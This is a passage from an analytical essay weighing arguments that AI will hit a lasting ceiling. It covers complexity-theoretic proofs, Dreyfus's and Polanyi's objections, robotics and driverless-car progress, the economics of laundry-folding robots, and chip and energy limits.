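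The argument is also partly circular. In one of the passages he quotes, the book defines complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough for reliable use in technology. Calling the mind a complex system in that sense assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

ChatGPT also poses a problem for the premise that engineers can build only what they can model. Nobody wrote down a model of English conversation before OpenAI trained it. Engineers chose a network and a training procedure, and training produced the ability to converse. Landgrebe and Smith count the trained network as an implicit mathematical model. That seems right, but it is a large concession. If training can produce models that nobody could have written, engineers can build something that copes with a system without understanding that system, and the dispute is now about how good such models can get.

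The universal approximation theorems show that a large enough network can come as close as you like to any continuous function. Landgrebe and Smith point out that these theorems don't show that training will find the right network. They also apply only to a fixed function over a bounded range of inputs, whereas the world keeps changing. These objections are true, and they mean that the theorems can't prove that networks will succeed, but they don't prove that networks will fail.

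Landgrebe and Smith count all of inanimate nature as complex, including the weather. Google DeepMind trained a network called GraphCast on 39 years of weather records, and in a 2023 comparison it beat the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of the measures. GraphCast is often wrong, especially about next week, but it is still useful. It shows that a trained network can do better on a complex system than equations that experts spent decades refining.

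### Conversation as a test

The book treats mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI, so its claims about conversation are a fair test of its argument. According to the passages Rapaport quotes, nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network whose replies would suit any given conversation as a whole. The book also predicts that machines would answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question and keep failing to understand puns.

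OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few months after the book came out. By July 2023, Rapaport thought ChatGPT arguably did produce replies that suited whole conversations, although he denied that it understood them. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people exchanged text messages with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the human. They judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona.

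The claim that nobody could begin to gather enough data looks wrong. Chatbots do still make mistakes that no competent person would, and five minutes of small talk is much easier than a month of dealing with a frightened family. Landgrebe and Smith could also insist that a machine must handle "any given conversation", but people fail that standard too.

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith put more effort into disputing test scores. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems on which the best systems scored near 80%. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code, leading models initially scored about 23%, though its tasks are longer and harder.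 Memorised solutions inflate scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which would have made scores too low.

Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad benchmarks don't show that AGI is impossible. They also predict that machines will fail to cope with sequences of text that were absent from their training. OpenAI's October manuscripts seem to count against this prediction, because they include computer-checked proofs about open problems, which had no known solutions for a model to train on. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics follows fixed rules and is not a complex system. The prediction would then need testing on messier work, and they don't give a score that would count against it.

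### A theorem about learning from people

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more formal argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They assume that thinking is a kind of computation and that some program behaves like a person, but they claim to prove that finding such a program by learning from examples is intractable.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect examples of situations and of what people do in them. Each situation *s* is a string of *n* zeros and ones. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *Bₛ* contains the ones that a person might show in situation *s*. The engineer's task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

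Pr[*A(s)* ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + *ε(n)*

*A* must choose a human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. The margin *ε(n)* can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If *n* is 1,000 and 5% of possible behaviours are human-like, guessing would succeed 5% of the time, and a program that succeeded 5.1% of the time could pass.

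Van Rooij and colleagues simplify the engineer's task in other ways. They assume that the data contain no errors, and they let the engineer use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The engineer also needs only a modest chance of success. They reason that if even this simplified problem is intractable, the real one must be harder.

"Intractable" here means NP-hard. Nearly all computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years.

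The proof is a reduction, meaning that it shows how a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of bits and *y* is a single bit, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no short program does appreciably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. It sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. The reduction then goes like this:

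1. Suppose that some learning method *M* solves AI-by-Learning quickly.
2. Take the pairs from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Call each *x* a "situation" and each *y* a "behaviour", and give them to *M*.
3. Run *M* several times, test the resulting programs on new pairs, and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.
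5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible. So *M* does not exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer from this that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call current systems "decoys" that look human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. They also argue that building the mind one ability at a time wouldn't help, because building the abilities and combining them quickly would mean solving the same intractable problem.

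### Whether the proof is about people at all

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the relabelling in step 2. *M* is supposed to learn from examples of human behaviour, but the pairs in a Perfect-vs-Chance problem can come from almost any source, and calling them situations and behaviours doesn't make them examples of human behaviour. *M* might learn very well from people and fail completely on these pairs, in which case the contradiction in step 5 doesn't arise.

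One could instead define AI-by-Learning so that *M* must work on any possible data. The proof can then succeed, but Guerzhoy points out that the result is no longer about human-like AI. It shows that even some patterns generated by simple programs are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

He also shows that the same reasoning would imply that learnable tasks are intractable. Every step holds equally well if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images, yet a neural network learned to label those photographs well in 2012. The reasoning would even make it intractable to learn whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey.

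The theorem's one restriction on the data is that a reasonably fast program must be able to generate the examples. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij regards this restriction as significant. It is a sensible assumption about people if thinking is efficient computation, but it also allows a great deal of behaviour that people never show. For instance, a fast program can scramble messages with a cryptographic function, and no known method could learn to unscramble them from examples. Human behaviour has much more structure than that, since people follow the rules of chess when they play it and mostly follow English grammar when they write in English.

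Repairing the proof would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour and a demonstration that this behaviour is hard to learn. Guerzhoy considers the argument that some human behaviour must be unlearnable because people can carry out any algorithm, including scrambling ones. But people can do very little of this in their heads, and writing out the intermediate steps may make the pattern easier to learn. A repaired proof would also have to allow for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Networks designed for images do well on photographs partly because of a suitable bias. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not that it is learnable.

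Language models offer some evidence that much of human behaviour can be learned. They predict the next word in human writing they have never seen far more often than chance, and the theorem requires only slightly better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that such systems go wrong in exponentially many situations. But their formula weights situations by how often they occur, so even a vast number of errors need not matter if those situations are very rare. A finite run of successes cannot contradict a theorem about what happens as *n* grows without limit, but it can make it less likely that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

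### Worst cases and ordinary cases

NP-hardness describes the worst case, which can matter little in practice. An example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every town on a list and returns home. With 60 towns there are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ possible routes, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The problem is NP-hard, and no known method is fast on every possible list.

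Real lists of stops are usually much easier to route than the worst cases. In 2006 William Cook and colleagues found the shortest tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that nothing shorter exists. Tours that are almost the shortest are even easier to find. Researchers have found a tour of 1.9 million places around the world that is proven to be within 0.05% of the shortest, which would be close enough for a delivery company. Human drivers can't solve the worst cases either, so the difficulty gives them no advantage over a computer.

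The essayist Gwern Branwen makes the general case against proofs based on computational complexity in *Complexity no Bar to AI* (2014). Complexity results describe how the computation required grows as problems get larger. They leave out constant factors, which can make one program thousands of times faster than another, and people can also buy more computers. An AI system also doesn't have to solve hard problems perfectly to overtake people, because a small advantage in ability can bring a much larger advantage in results.

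Worst-case results can matter, because some problems are hard in nearly every case, and banks rely on such problems to encrypt payments. The theorem would be a real obstacle to human-level AI if learning from people were also hard in nearly every case, as breaking a cipher is, but the proof gives no reason to think it is.

### Children and evolution

If the theorem showed that nothing could learn human behaviour from examples in a reasonable time, it would seem to rule out children learning it. A child sees a limited number of situations, watches what people do, and within about twenty years behaves enough like them to hold a job.

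Defenders can rightly say that children don't start from nothing. Genes give them brains with strong built-in biases, so they need to learn only what remains. But the theorem is supposed to cover every learning method, including those with helpful biases. If the right bias lets a child learn human behaviour, then the behaviour is learnable, and engineers might find a suitable bias too. They might have trouble finding it, but the theorem doesn't address that difficulty.

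Evolution is a weaker counterexample. The theorem, even if sound, would not rule it out, because evolution had billions of years and no examples to imitate, and whatever behaviour our ancestors ended up with counted as human by definition. But evolution does show that human abilities can arise without anything learning to copy people, and a machine could take a similar route. DeepMind's AlphaZero became far better than any human at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Employers mostly want the work done and often don't care whether the worker does it like a person, so a proof that machines can't imitate people would not show that machines can't do people's jobs.

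### Whether anyone could prove that a machine is intelligent

Some results concern recognising an intelligent machine, not building one. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that no procedure could decide, for every program, whether it is intelligent. They relied on Rice's theorem, which is related to the halting problem. Under this theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on a program's outputs and some programs have it while others don't. For example, no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever print the number 7.

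In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues that intelligence probably depends on a program's speed as well as its output. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have been much less inclined to call it intelligent, even if its answers were the same. Two programs with identical outputs could then differ in intelligence, so Rice's theorem would not apply.

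Intelligence may be undecidable even if it depends on a program's workings as well as its outputs. Some properties that depend on a program's workings are easy to check, such as how many internal states it has, while others are undecidable. Fox conjectures that speed plays a role in intelligence and leaves the question open until someone defines intelligence precisely enough to settle it. If the definition mentions only outputs, and some programs meet it while others don't, then Rice's theorem applies and no general test for intelligence can exist.

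Undecidability does not impose a silicon ceiling. If a property is undecidable, no single procedure can determine for every program whether it has the property, but many programs may still have it. Engineers might even be able to prove that a particular program has it, if they designed the program with the proof in mind. Employers don't require such proof anyway. Hospitals hire nurses based on exams, references and a trial period, and could judge a machine in much the same way.

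Fox also discusses the possibility that machines reach general intelligence but never get far ahead of people. Machines would be better at some activities, such as chess, and people at others, such as perception, leaving the two about level overall. He finds this hard to believe, and it will become harder to defend if machines keep overtaking people in one field after another. He also thinks it reflects a parochial scale of intelligence that runs from a mouse to Einstein, as though nothing could be much more intelligent than Einstein. Even if chips stopped improving, better algorithms could still make machines more intelligent.

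These are reasonable objections to the idea that people and machines will stay level overall, but they don't rule out a partial silicon ceiling. The list of things people do better could keep shrinking for a century without ever becoming empty. The possibility of intelligence far above Einstein's is also weak evidence that a machine could turn a frail patient without hurting her. Fox's own example of a human strength is perception. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec grouped perception with movement as abilities that come easily to a small child but are very hard to give to a machine.

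## Unspoken skill and physical work

Moravec's paradox is that what is easy for people is often hard for machines. Moravec noted in 1988 that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at draughts or intelligence tests but had trouble with perception and movement. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, gives radiology as an example. AI might read mammograms better than a radiologist, but the US occupational database O*NET lists 26 other tasks for the job, such as comforting a worried patient, and AI was not very good at those.

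Polanyi's paradox is that people can have skills they can't fully explain. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, retells Polanyi's example of riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebars to the left. For a given lean, the sharpness of the turn she needs is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and learning it wouldn't make them ride better.

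Turning a frail patient in bed illustrates both paradoxes. A nurse can't say exactly how hard she is gripping or how she knows that he is about to slip, and a machine doing the job would need something like her hands. If machines could acquire only skills that somebody had written down, or if nobody could ever build good enough hands, there would be a silicon ceiling for AI in many jobs.

Moravec explained his paradox by evolution. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years finding food and escaping danger, and the ones who saw and moved well survived. Seeing and walking now feel easy because the brain does an enormous amount of work we never notice. Arithmetic is so recent that the brain's tens of billions of neurons can handle only about one digit a second.

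This explains why early researchers underestimated how hard perception is, but it doesn't show that machines can't perceive. How long ago an ability evolved is also an unreliable guide to how hard it is to engineer. Recognising objects by sight is an ancient ability, and neural networks became good at it in 2012, well before any machine did much original mathematics.

### Dreyfus's argument from everyday situations

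Hubert Dreyfus spent the summer of 1964 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, examining the prospects for thinking machines. His conclusions appeared the next year. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Everyday situations are open-ended, so almost any fact may turn out to matter.
2. People cope without listing the facts. They stay dimly aware of many things at once, sense which ones are essential, and leave meanings vague until they need to be precise.
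3. A digital computer can use only information that is already explicit, separate and unambiguous.
4. Nobody can finish putting an everyday situation into that form.
5. So digital computers cannot match people in everyday situations.

Dreyfus illustrates the fourth premise with a bet on a horse race. A machine given the horse's age, jockey and past results might do better than an average tipster. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner. The machine could never finish checking every such possibility, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes miss the fact that decides the race.

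Rules also need further rules about when to apply them. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, gives the example of a program that has to interpret the word "hot". If one rule defines it as high in temperature and another as spicy, the program needs a third rule for choosing, perhaps that "hot" means spicy when the text is about Mexican food. But such a text may also mention a hot plate. Every exception requires another rule, with no obvious end.

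Dreyfus thought everyday intelligence would need computers of an entirely different sort, for which the brain was the only existing model. His argument is therefore about digital computers, not all possible machines, and it depends on the third premise. People also miss the jockey's quarrel most of the time. Saying that they keep such facts on the "fringe" of consciousness names the ability without explaining how it works, so it gives little reason to think a machine could not have it.

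### What he said about chess

Chess became the popular test of Dreyfus's views, and people often misreport what he said about it. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Dreyfus replied in his 1965 report that no program could yet play even amateur chess, and that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Simon's program in 35 moves. *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* (Martin and Williams, 2025) traces how journalists turned this into a claim that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old.

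In 1967 Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Mac Hack*, the program was the first to compete in human tournaments and earn a rating. Thirty years later IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Dreyfus said on television the next day that he had always thought computers could, in principle, play at that level, because chess is a formal game.

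Dreyfus was half right about his own record. The 1965 report says that a computer could in principle work through every possible game. But it also classes chess and go as "uncomputable" in practice, and it doubts the obvious remedy of giving the program rules of thumb for picking promising moves. Dreyfus argues that a program can't judge whether a piece is in danger without considering whether a forced mate is possible, and can't judge that without knowing which pieces are in danger. As programmers refined their definitions, the program would end up in a loop. He wrote that the program would then be limited in principle.

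Martin and Williams think he overlooked a third approach. Deep Blue stored 700,000 grandmaster games and favoured moves that had worked well in them, so it could use the players' skill without anyone putting that skill into words. This is a good point, but Deep Blue won mainly by examining more than 100 million positions a second. Programmers avoided the loop by stopping the search at some depth and roughly estimating who was ahead, which worked well enough when the program searched deeply enough.

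### Learning a skill without stating it

Polanyi's paradox is a serious obstacle if programmers have to write the rules. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), a report by US scientific advisers, describes how AI research moved from writing programs by hand to training them on examples. In one case, researchers trained a neural network on more than 100,000 pictures of skin blemishes, each labelled as cancerous or not, so dermatologists didn't have to explain how they recognise cancer.

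This greatly weakens Dreyfus's third premise. The network's connection strengths are separate, explicit numbers in a digital computer, but none of them is a rule about skin. A system's arithmetic can be explicit without anyone having made the skill explicit. Dreyfus quotes the engineer Claude Shannon's suggestion that pattern recognition might need a computer whose individual components have no simple, easily described function. That is a fair description of a neural network, and ordinary digital chips can run one.

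Fjelland, who defends Dreyfus, accepts that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo showed that computers can handle tacit knowledge. Go experts often rely on intuition and can say only that a position has "good shape". AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from 150,000 games between competent players and then by playing against itself.

Brey reports that Dreyfus thought neural networks fitted his account of skill better than rules did, but doubted that they would generalise sensibly. Someone who has eaten apples only indoors, for example, knows that they are also edible outdoors. To draw such conclusions, a network must pick out which past experience matters, and anything it has learned might be relevant. On this view, it would need to be about as complex as a brain, with a human-like body and something like a human upbringing.

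Language models are strong evidence that a program can acquire common sense without a body or a human upbringing, at least the common sense that people can express in words. To predict the last word of "I parked my car in the garage", a model has to pick up something about where people leave cars. The National Academies also describe GPT-4 working out how to stack an odd collection of objects, although it had never stacked anything. In 2001 Brey wrote that no program could understand language well or answer open-ended questions about a text, but programs without bodies now do both.

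A weaker form of the objection still holds. A network learns whatever pattern works on its examples, and it may fail where that pattern breaks down. Fjelland describes a network that told huskies from wolves with 90% accuracy, but its makers found that it was detecting the snow in the wolf pictures. Networks also need examples to learn from. The internet holds vast amounts of text, but hardly anyone has recorded how hard nurses grip their patients. People could reduce this shortage of data by putting sensors in gloves.

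### Whether computers are "in the world"

Fjelland thinks that AlphaGo's success doesn't carry over to ordinary life, because Go is an idealised world with fixed rules. His own argument has four steps:

1. Human-like intelligence requires knowing what causes what.
2. Correlations alone can't distinguish a cause from its effect. To do that, one has to change something and see what happens.
3. Computers can't do this, because they are not in the world. They have no body, no childhood and no culture.
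4. So computers will never have human-like general intelligence.

The second premise is true of discovering causes, but not of learning about them from others. A nurse knows that penicillin can kill an allergic patient because she read it or somebody told her, and a computer can also learn from reports of other people's experiments. The third premise is true of a program that only answers questions, but not of a robot that pushes a cup and records what happens. Fjelland says that computers will fall short "as long as" they do not grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world, which leaves open whether engineers could build ones that do.

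Some of his evidence is outdated. He chatted with Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot, which called one of his questions dumb and couldn't explain why. But Mitsuku relied on hand-written replies, so we can infer little from its failures about trained systems such as GPT-4.5, which usually passed for a human.

He takes a better example from the writer Theodore Roszak. A skilled psychiatrist listens carefully to his terrified, suicidal patients, yet they all get worse. His office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp, and the patients are prisoners there. No study of their brain chemistry would have explained their condition. Anyone could tell a computer where the office is in one sentence, but somebody has to realise that the location matters. This is Dreyfus's problem of relevance again, and it arises whether or not the psychiatrist has a body.

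### Robots in unfamiliar places

Robots have done paid physical work for decades, mostly in places set up for them. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and about 4.7 million in operation. Most repeat programmed movements on parts that arrive in the same position every time. Homes and hospital wards are much less predictable.

The Californian company Physical Intelligence trains neural networks to control robots. In April 2025 it reported that its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it often made mistakes. A successor model that November also learned from its own practice and from human corrections. This extra training roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the work done per hour on some of the hardest tasks. The company says one robot made espresso for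 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These are the company's own tests, and one long run doesn't show how often the robots usually fail.

Results on a shared test were much less impressive. Academic researchers organised the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which set 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation and supplied thousands of human demonstrations. The winning entry scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. Simulated cloth and cupboards differ from real ones, so the score is only a rough guide to how well a robot would do in a real kitchen.

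Humanoid robots have started factory work on a small scale. Figure, another Californian company, says its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina, running for roughly 1,250 hours over about 11 months. They repeated a single task, with a target of 84 seconds per cycle. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, but some of these were for laboratories and exhibitions, so fewer were doing paid work.

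Physical work looks like an unsolved problem for robots. Within a few years they moved from fixed tasks to unfamiliar homes, and practice reduced their errors. But most paid physical work requires far more reliability than a demonstration does, and these results don't show that the same methods will achieve it. If AGI must include physical work, as the computer scientist Tim Dettmers argues, robots still need to improve a great deal.

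### Driverless cars

Driving is a good test case because experts once used it to illustrate Polanyi's paradox. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane wrote that a left turn across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it is hard to imagine finding rules that reproduce a driver's behavior. Engineers then made progress so quickly that they became overconfident. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years.

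Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public eight years later, in October 2020, and only in part of Phoenix. By February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. Other companies did worse. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business, Cruise, in December 2024, a year after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

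In a 2025 study, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities over 56.7 million miles. The cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury, though such crashes are rare, so the plausible range is wide, from 39% to 99%. Most of the researchers work for Waymo. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the study doesn't show that the cars are safer than a careful professional.

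The cars still depend on people in some unusual situations. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of them stopped at junctions where the traffic lights were dead. They were designed to treat such junctions as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and the requests piled up. Dreyfus would have recognised the difficulty, since even a human driver who had never seen a whole district without traffic lights would usually have edged across.

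The difficulty of automating tacit skill delayed self-driving cars by years, but Waymo's cars now carry paying passengers, so steering and braking are no longer a plausible example of a permanent limit. Waymo still operates only in areas that it has mapped and tested, and a taxi driver's job also includes lifting suitcases and helping frail passengers to the door.

### Folding a shirt

Folding laundry is a simple job that can combine several obstacles. A worker takes a crumpled shirt from a pile, finds the shoulders, spreads it flat, folds it and puts it on a stack.

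Perception was once the slowest part of folding laundry with a robot. A crumpled shirt can take countless shapes, and most of it is hidden. In 2010 Jeremy Maitin-Shepard, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues at Berkeley built a robot that folded 50 out of 50 unfamiliar towels, but it took about 25 minutes per towel and spent much of that time looking for corners. In 2022 Yahav Avigal and colleagues used a trained network to fold crumpled garments in under two minutes on average, with a 93% success rate. Researchers seem to have largely solved the problem of seeing cloth well enough to fold it.

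Touch is harder for machines. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which help a worker feel whether she is holding one layer of cloth or two. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that companies training robots mainly on video are leaving out the most important data. He cites experiments in which people with numbed fingertips struggled to pick up and strike a match, even though they could see it. If he is right, learning from video alone has a method limit, but better sensors and recordings of touch could overcome it. Turning a frail patient certainly requires touch, but folding clothes may not require much, since robots already fold shirts with simple grippers.

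Dexterity includes recovering when the cloth slips or a sleeve catches. Physical Intelligence's two-hour run suggests that robots can learn this through practice. Sewing is harder, because the machine must keep two limp pieces of fabric aligned while they move under a needle. In 2016 the inventor Jonathan Zornow avoided this problem by stiffening the fabric with a substance that washes out, which let an ordinary industrial robot sew a T-shirt. Both jobs look like unsolved engineering problems, and Zornow's method shows that a machine need not do a job the way a person does.

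The cost per shirt depends heavily on how many hours the robot works. Suppose it costs $50,000, lasts three years, folds 40 shirts an hour and needs $2 an hour for power and repairs. In a commercial laundry that runs it for 4,000 hours a year, each shirt costs about 15 cents. A person who earns $20 an hour and folds 120 shirts an hour costs about 17 cents a shirt. If the robot needs five minutes of that person's help every hour, its cost rises to nearly 20 cents a shirt and the person is cheaper. In a home where it works one hour a week, each shirt costs about $8. Cost, rather than any limit on ability, could therefore keep people folding shirts long after a robot had learned how, though a cheaper or faster robot would change the comparison.

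## Limits of chips, energy and cost

The computer inside a laundry robot adds little to the price of a shirt, but a machine that could do any job might need far more computing power. Chips might never supply enough of it at a price that competes with wages. This hardware limit would be the most literal kind of silicon ceiling. Whether it exists depends on how much computing the work takes and how much computing a given amount of energy and money can provide. Engineers know much more about the second than the first. They measure computing power in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) a computer does each second.

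### The physical minimum

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, *T* is the temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The bit could have been 0 or 1 before the erasure but is always 0 afterwards, so the memory has become more orderly. The second law of thermodynamics requires at least as much disorder to appear elsewhere, and it appears as heat.

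Nvidia's B200 AI chip draws about 1,000 watts and does up to 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Each operation therefore takes about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 150 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. This ratio overstates the waste, because ordinary circuits erase many bits during one multiplication. If they erase 1,000, the chip uses about 150,000 times the minimum.

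Silicon probably can't close most of that gap. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) points to a limit on the transistor itself. At room temperature, cutting the current through a switched-off transistor tenfold takes a voltage change of at least 60 millivolts, whatever the transistor's material or shape. A transistor needs several such steps to switch cleanly, so engineers can't keep lowering the voltage to reduce the energy each switch uses. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give any rival technology less than a 1% chance of replacing the transistor worldwide by 2043. Sanders studied possible replacements before joining OpenAI. But the 60-millivolt limit applies to only one kind of switch, which brains don't use, and Landauer's limit doesn't apply to "reversible" computers, which would avoid erasing bits.

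Physical limits still leave a great deal of room for more computing. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate that fundamental physics would feasibly allow computers on Earth to do 10⁴⁰ FLOP a year. They put one human brain at about 10²³ FLOP a year, so that total would allow 10¹⁷ simulated workers, or more than ten million for every living person. Computers using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth could reach 10⁴⁰ FLOP a year even if each operation took about 50,000 times Landauer's minimum energy for one bit.

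To reach 10⁴⁰ FLOP a year, engineers would need chips roughly 3,000 times as efficient as a B200, and nobody knows how to make them. The number of AI workers that computing power could support also depends on how much computation a human brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think a brain may do as much as 10²¹ FLOP/s, over 300,000 times the rate that Erdil and Besiroglu assume. On that estimate, 100 million AI workers running on 2023 chips would use about as much power as all the sunlight reaching the Earth, but 10⁴⁰ FLOP a year would still be enough for 300 billion AI workers.

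A human brain uses little energy, even over years of learning. A commenter on the forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* notes that training an exceptionally intelligent human mind takes at most 3 megawatt-hours. That is what a 20-watt brain uses in 17 years, and at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour the energy would cost about $300.

### Dettmers's argument that scaling is nearly over

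The strongest case for a hardware limit is about engineering and money, and it comes from a specialist in running AI models on less memory. Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues as follows:

1. Computing requires moving data as well as doing arithmetic, and as transistors shrink, memory becomes more expensive relative to arithmetic.
2. In any field, steady progress needs exponentially growing resources.
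3. AI seemed to escape this because chips were improving exponentially too, so developers got steady gains for roughly steady increases in spending.
4. Chips stopped getting much more performance per dollar around 2018. Designers have since relied on one-off features, and these are nearly used up.
5. Steady gains therefore now need exponentially growing spending, which will become physically infeasible in one or two years.
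6. So AGI, which in his view must include physical work, will not happen.

The first step is sound. A chip keeps small amounts of data in memory close to its arithmetic circuits and larger amounts further away, where fetching them takes longer. In 2014 the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz estimated that fetching a 32-bit number from a separate memory chip took more than 100 times as much energy as multiplying it. Dettmers says that a manufacturer could easily make a chip that did 10¹⁹ operations a second, but that it would be useless because no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

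Suppose a language model has 80 billion connection strengths, each stored in one byte, and runs on a chip that reads 8 trillion bytes a second, roughly the speed of a B200. To produce one word fragment, the chip has to read all 80 billion bytes, which takes a hundredth of a second. It does about 160 billion operations in that time, or 1.6 × 10¹³ a second, which is under 1% of what its arithmetic circuits can do. If 100 people use the model at once, the chip can read the strengths once for all of them and do 100 times as much useful arithmetic. In practice it gains less, because it also has to read a separate record of each conversation.

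Dettmers gives two reasons for the second step. Resources take up space, so bringing more of them together in one place gets harder. New ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones, so each adds less. His example is particle physics, where experiments cost billions of dollars and have mostly ruled theories out. The general pattern is plausible, but the size of the effect varies greatly between fields, and he doesn't calculate it for AI.

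The one-off features in step 4 include circuits designed for the multiplications that neural networks use, faster memory stacked beside the processor, and numbers stored in fewer bits. A chip can do more operations on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, and still more on 4-bit ones, but designers can't keep halving the number of bits for long. Dettmers expects improvements in connecting chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027 as well. After that, he sees little room for improvement beyond better memory and cheaper chip packaging.

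Even if all this is right, the last step also requires that AI still be below human level when scaling ends. The essay doesn't measure how far AI has to go, so a reader could accept the first five steps and still expect AGI next year. Dettmers says that human intelligence is at a physical limit, because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to supply two larger brains, and that computers are approaching similar limits. But the limit on food doesn't apply to a data centre, which can use millions of times as much power as a brain.

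His evidence about small companies also weakens the conclusion. Moonshot AI and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, get close to the best models with far less hardware, and he thinks better software could let them take the lead. In that case, AI could keep improving after chips stopped improving.

He is inconsistent about physical work. He calls it the largest part of the economy, then argues that robots will have limited effects because factories are already automated and the remaining tasks are not economically meaningful. But hospitals pay a great deal for people to wash and turn patients. His better point is that data about physical tasks is expensive to collect, though this would limit a training method more than the hardware.

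### Spare capacity in existing chips

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice-president of the computing company Together AI, published a reply a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he accepts that the constraints are real but thinks current systems are nowhere near them. Large training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' computing capacity, and running finished models for customers often uses less than 10%.

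Fu also calls models "lagging indicators" of hardware, since it takes time to build a cluster, train a model on it and release the result, so the models people were judging in late 2025 came from older chips. HumanX's *Building for compute that doesn't exist yet but almost does*, which advertises a talk by Fu, lists clusters ten times larger, chips two to three times faster and software at least three times more efficient. Together these multiply to 60 to 90 times as much effective computing, close to the "two orders of magnitude" that Fu claims. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, the chip analyst similarly says that designing models, software and chips together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one.

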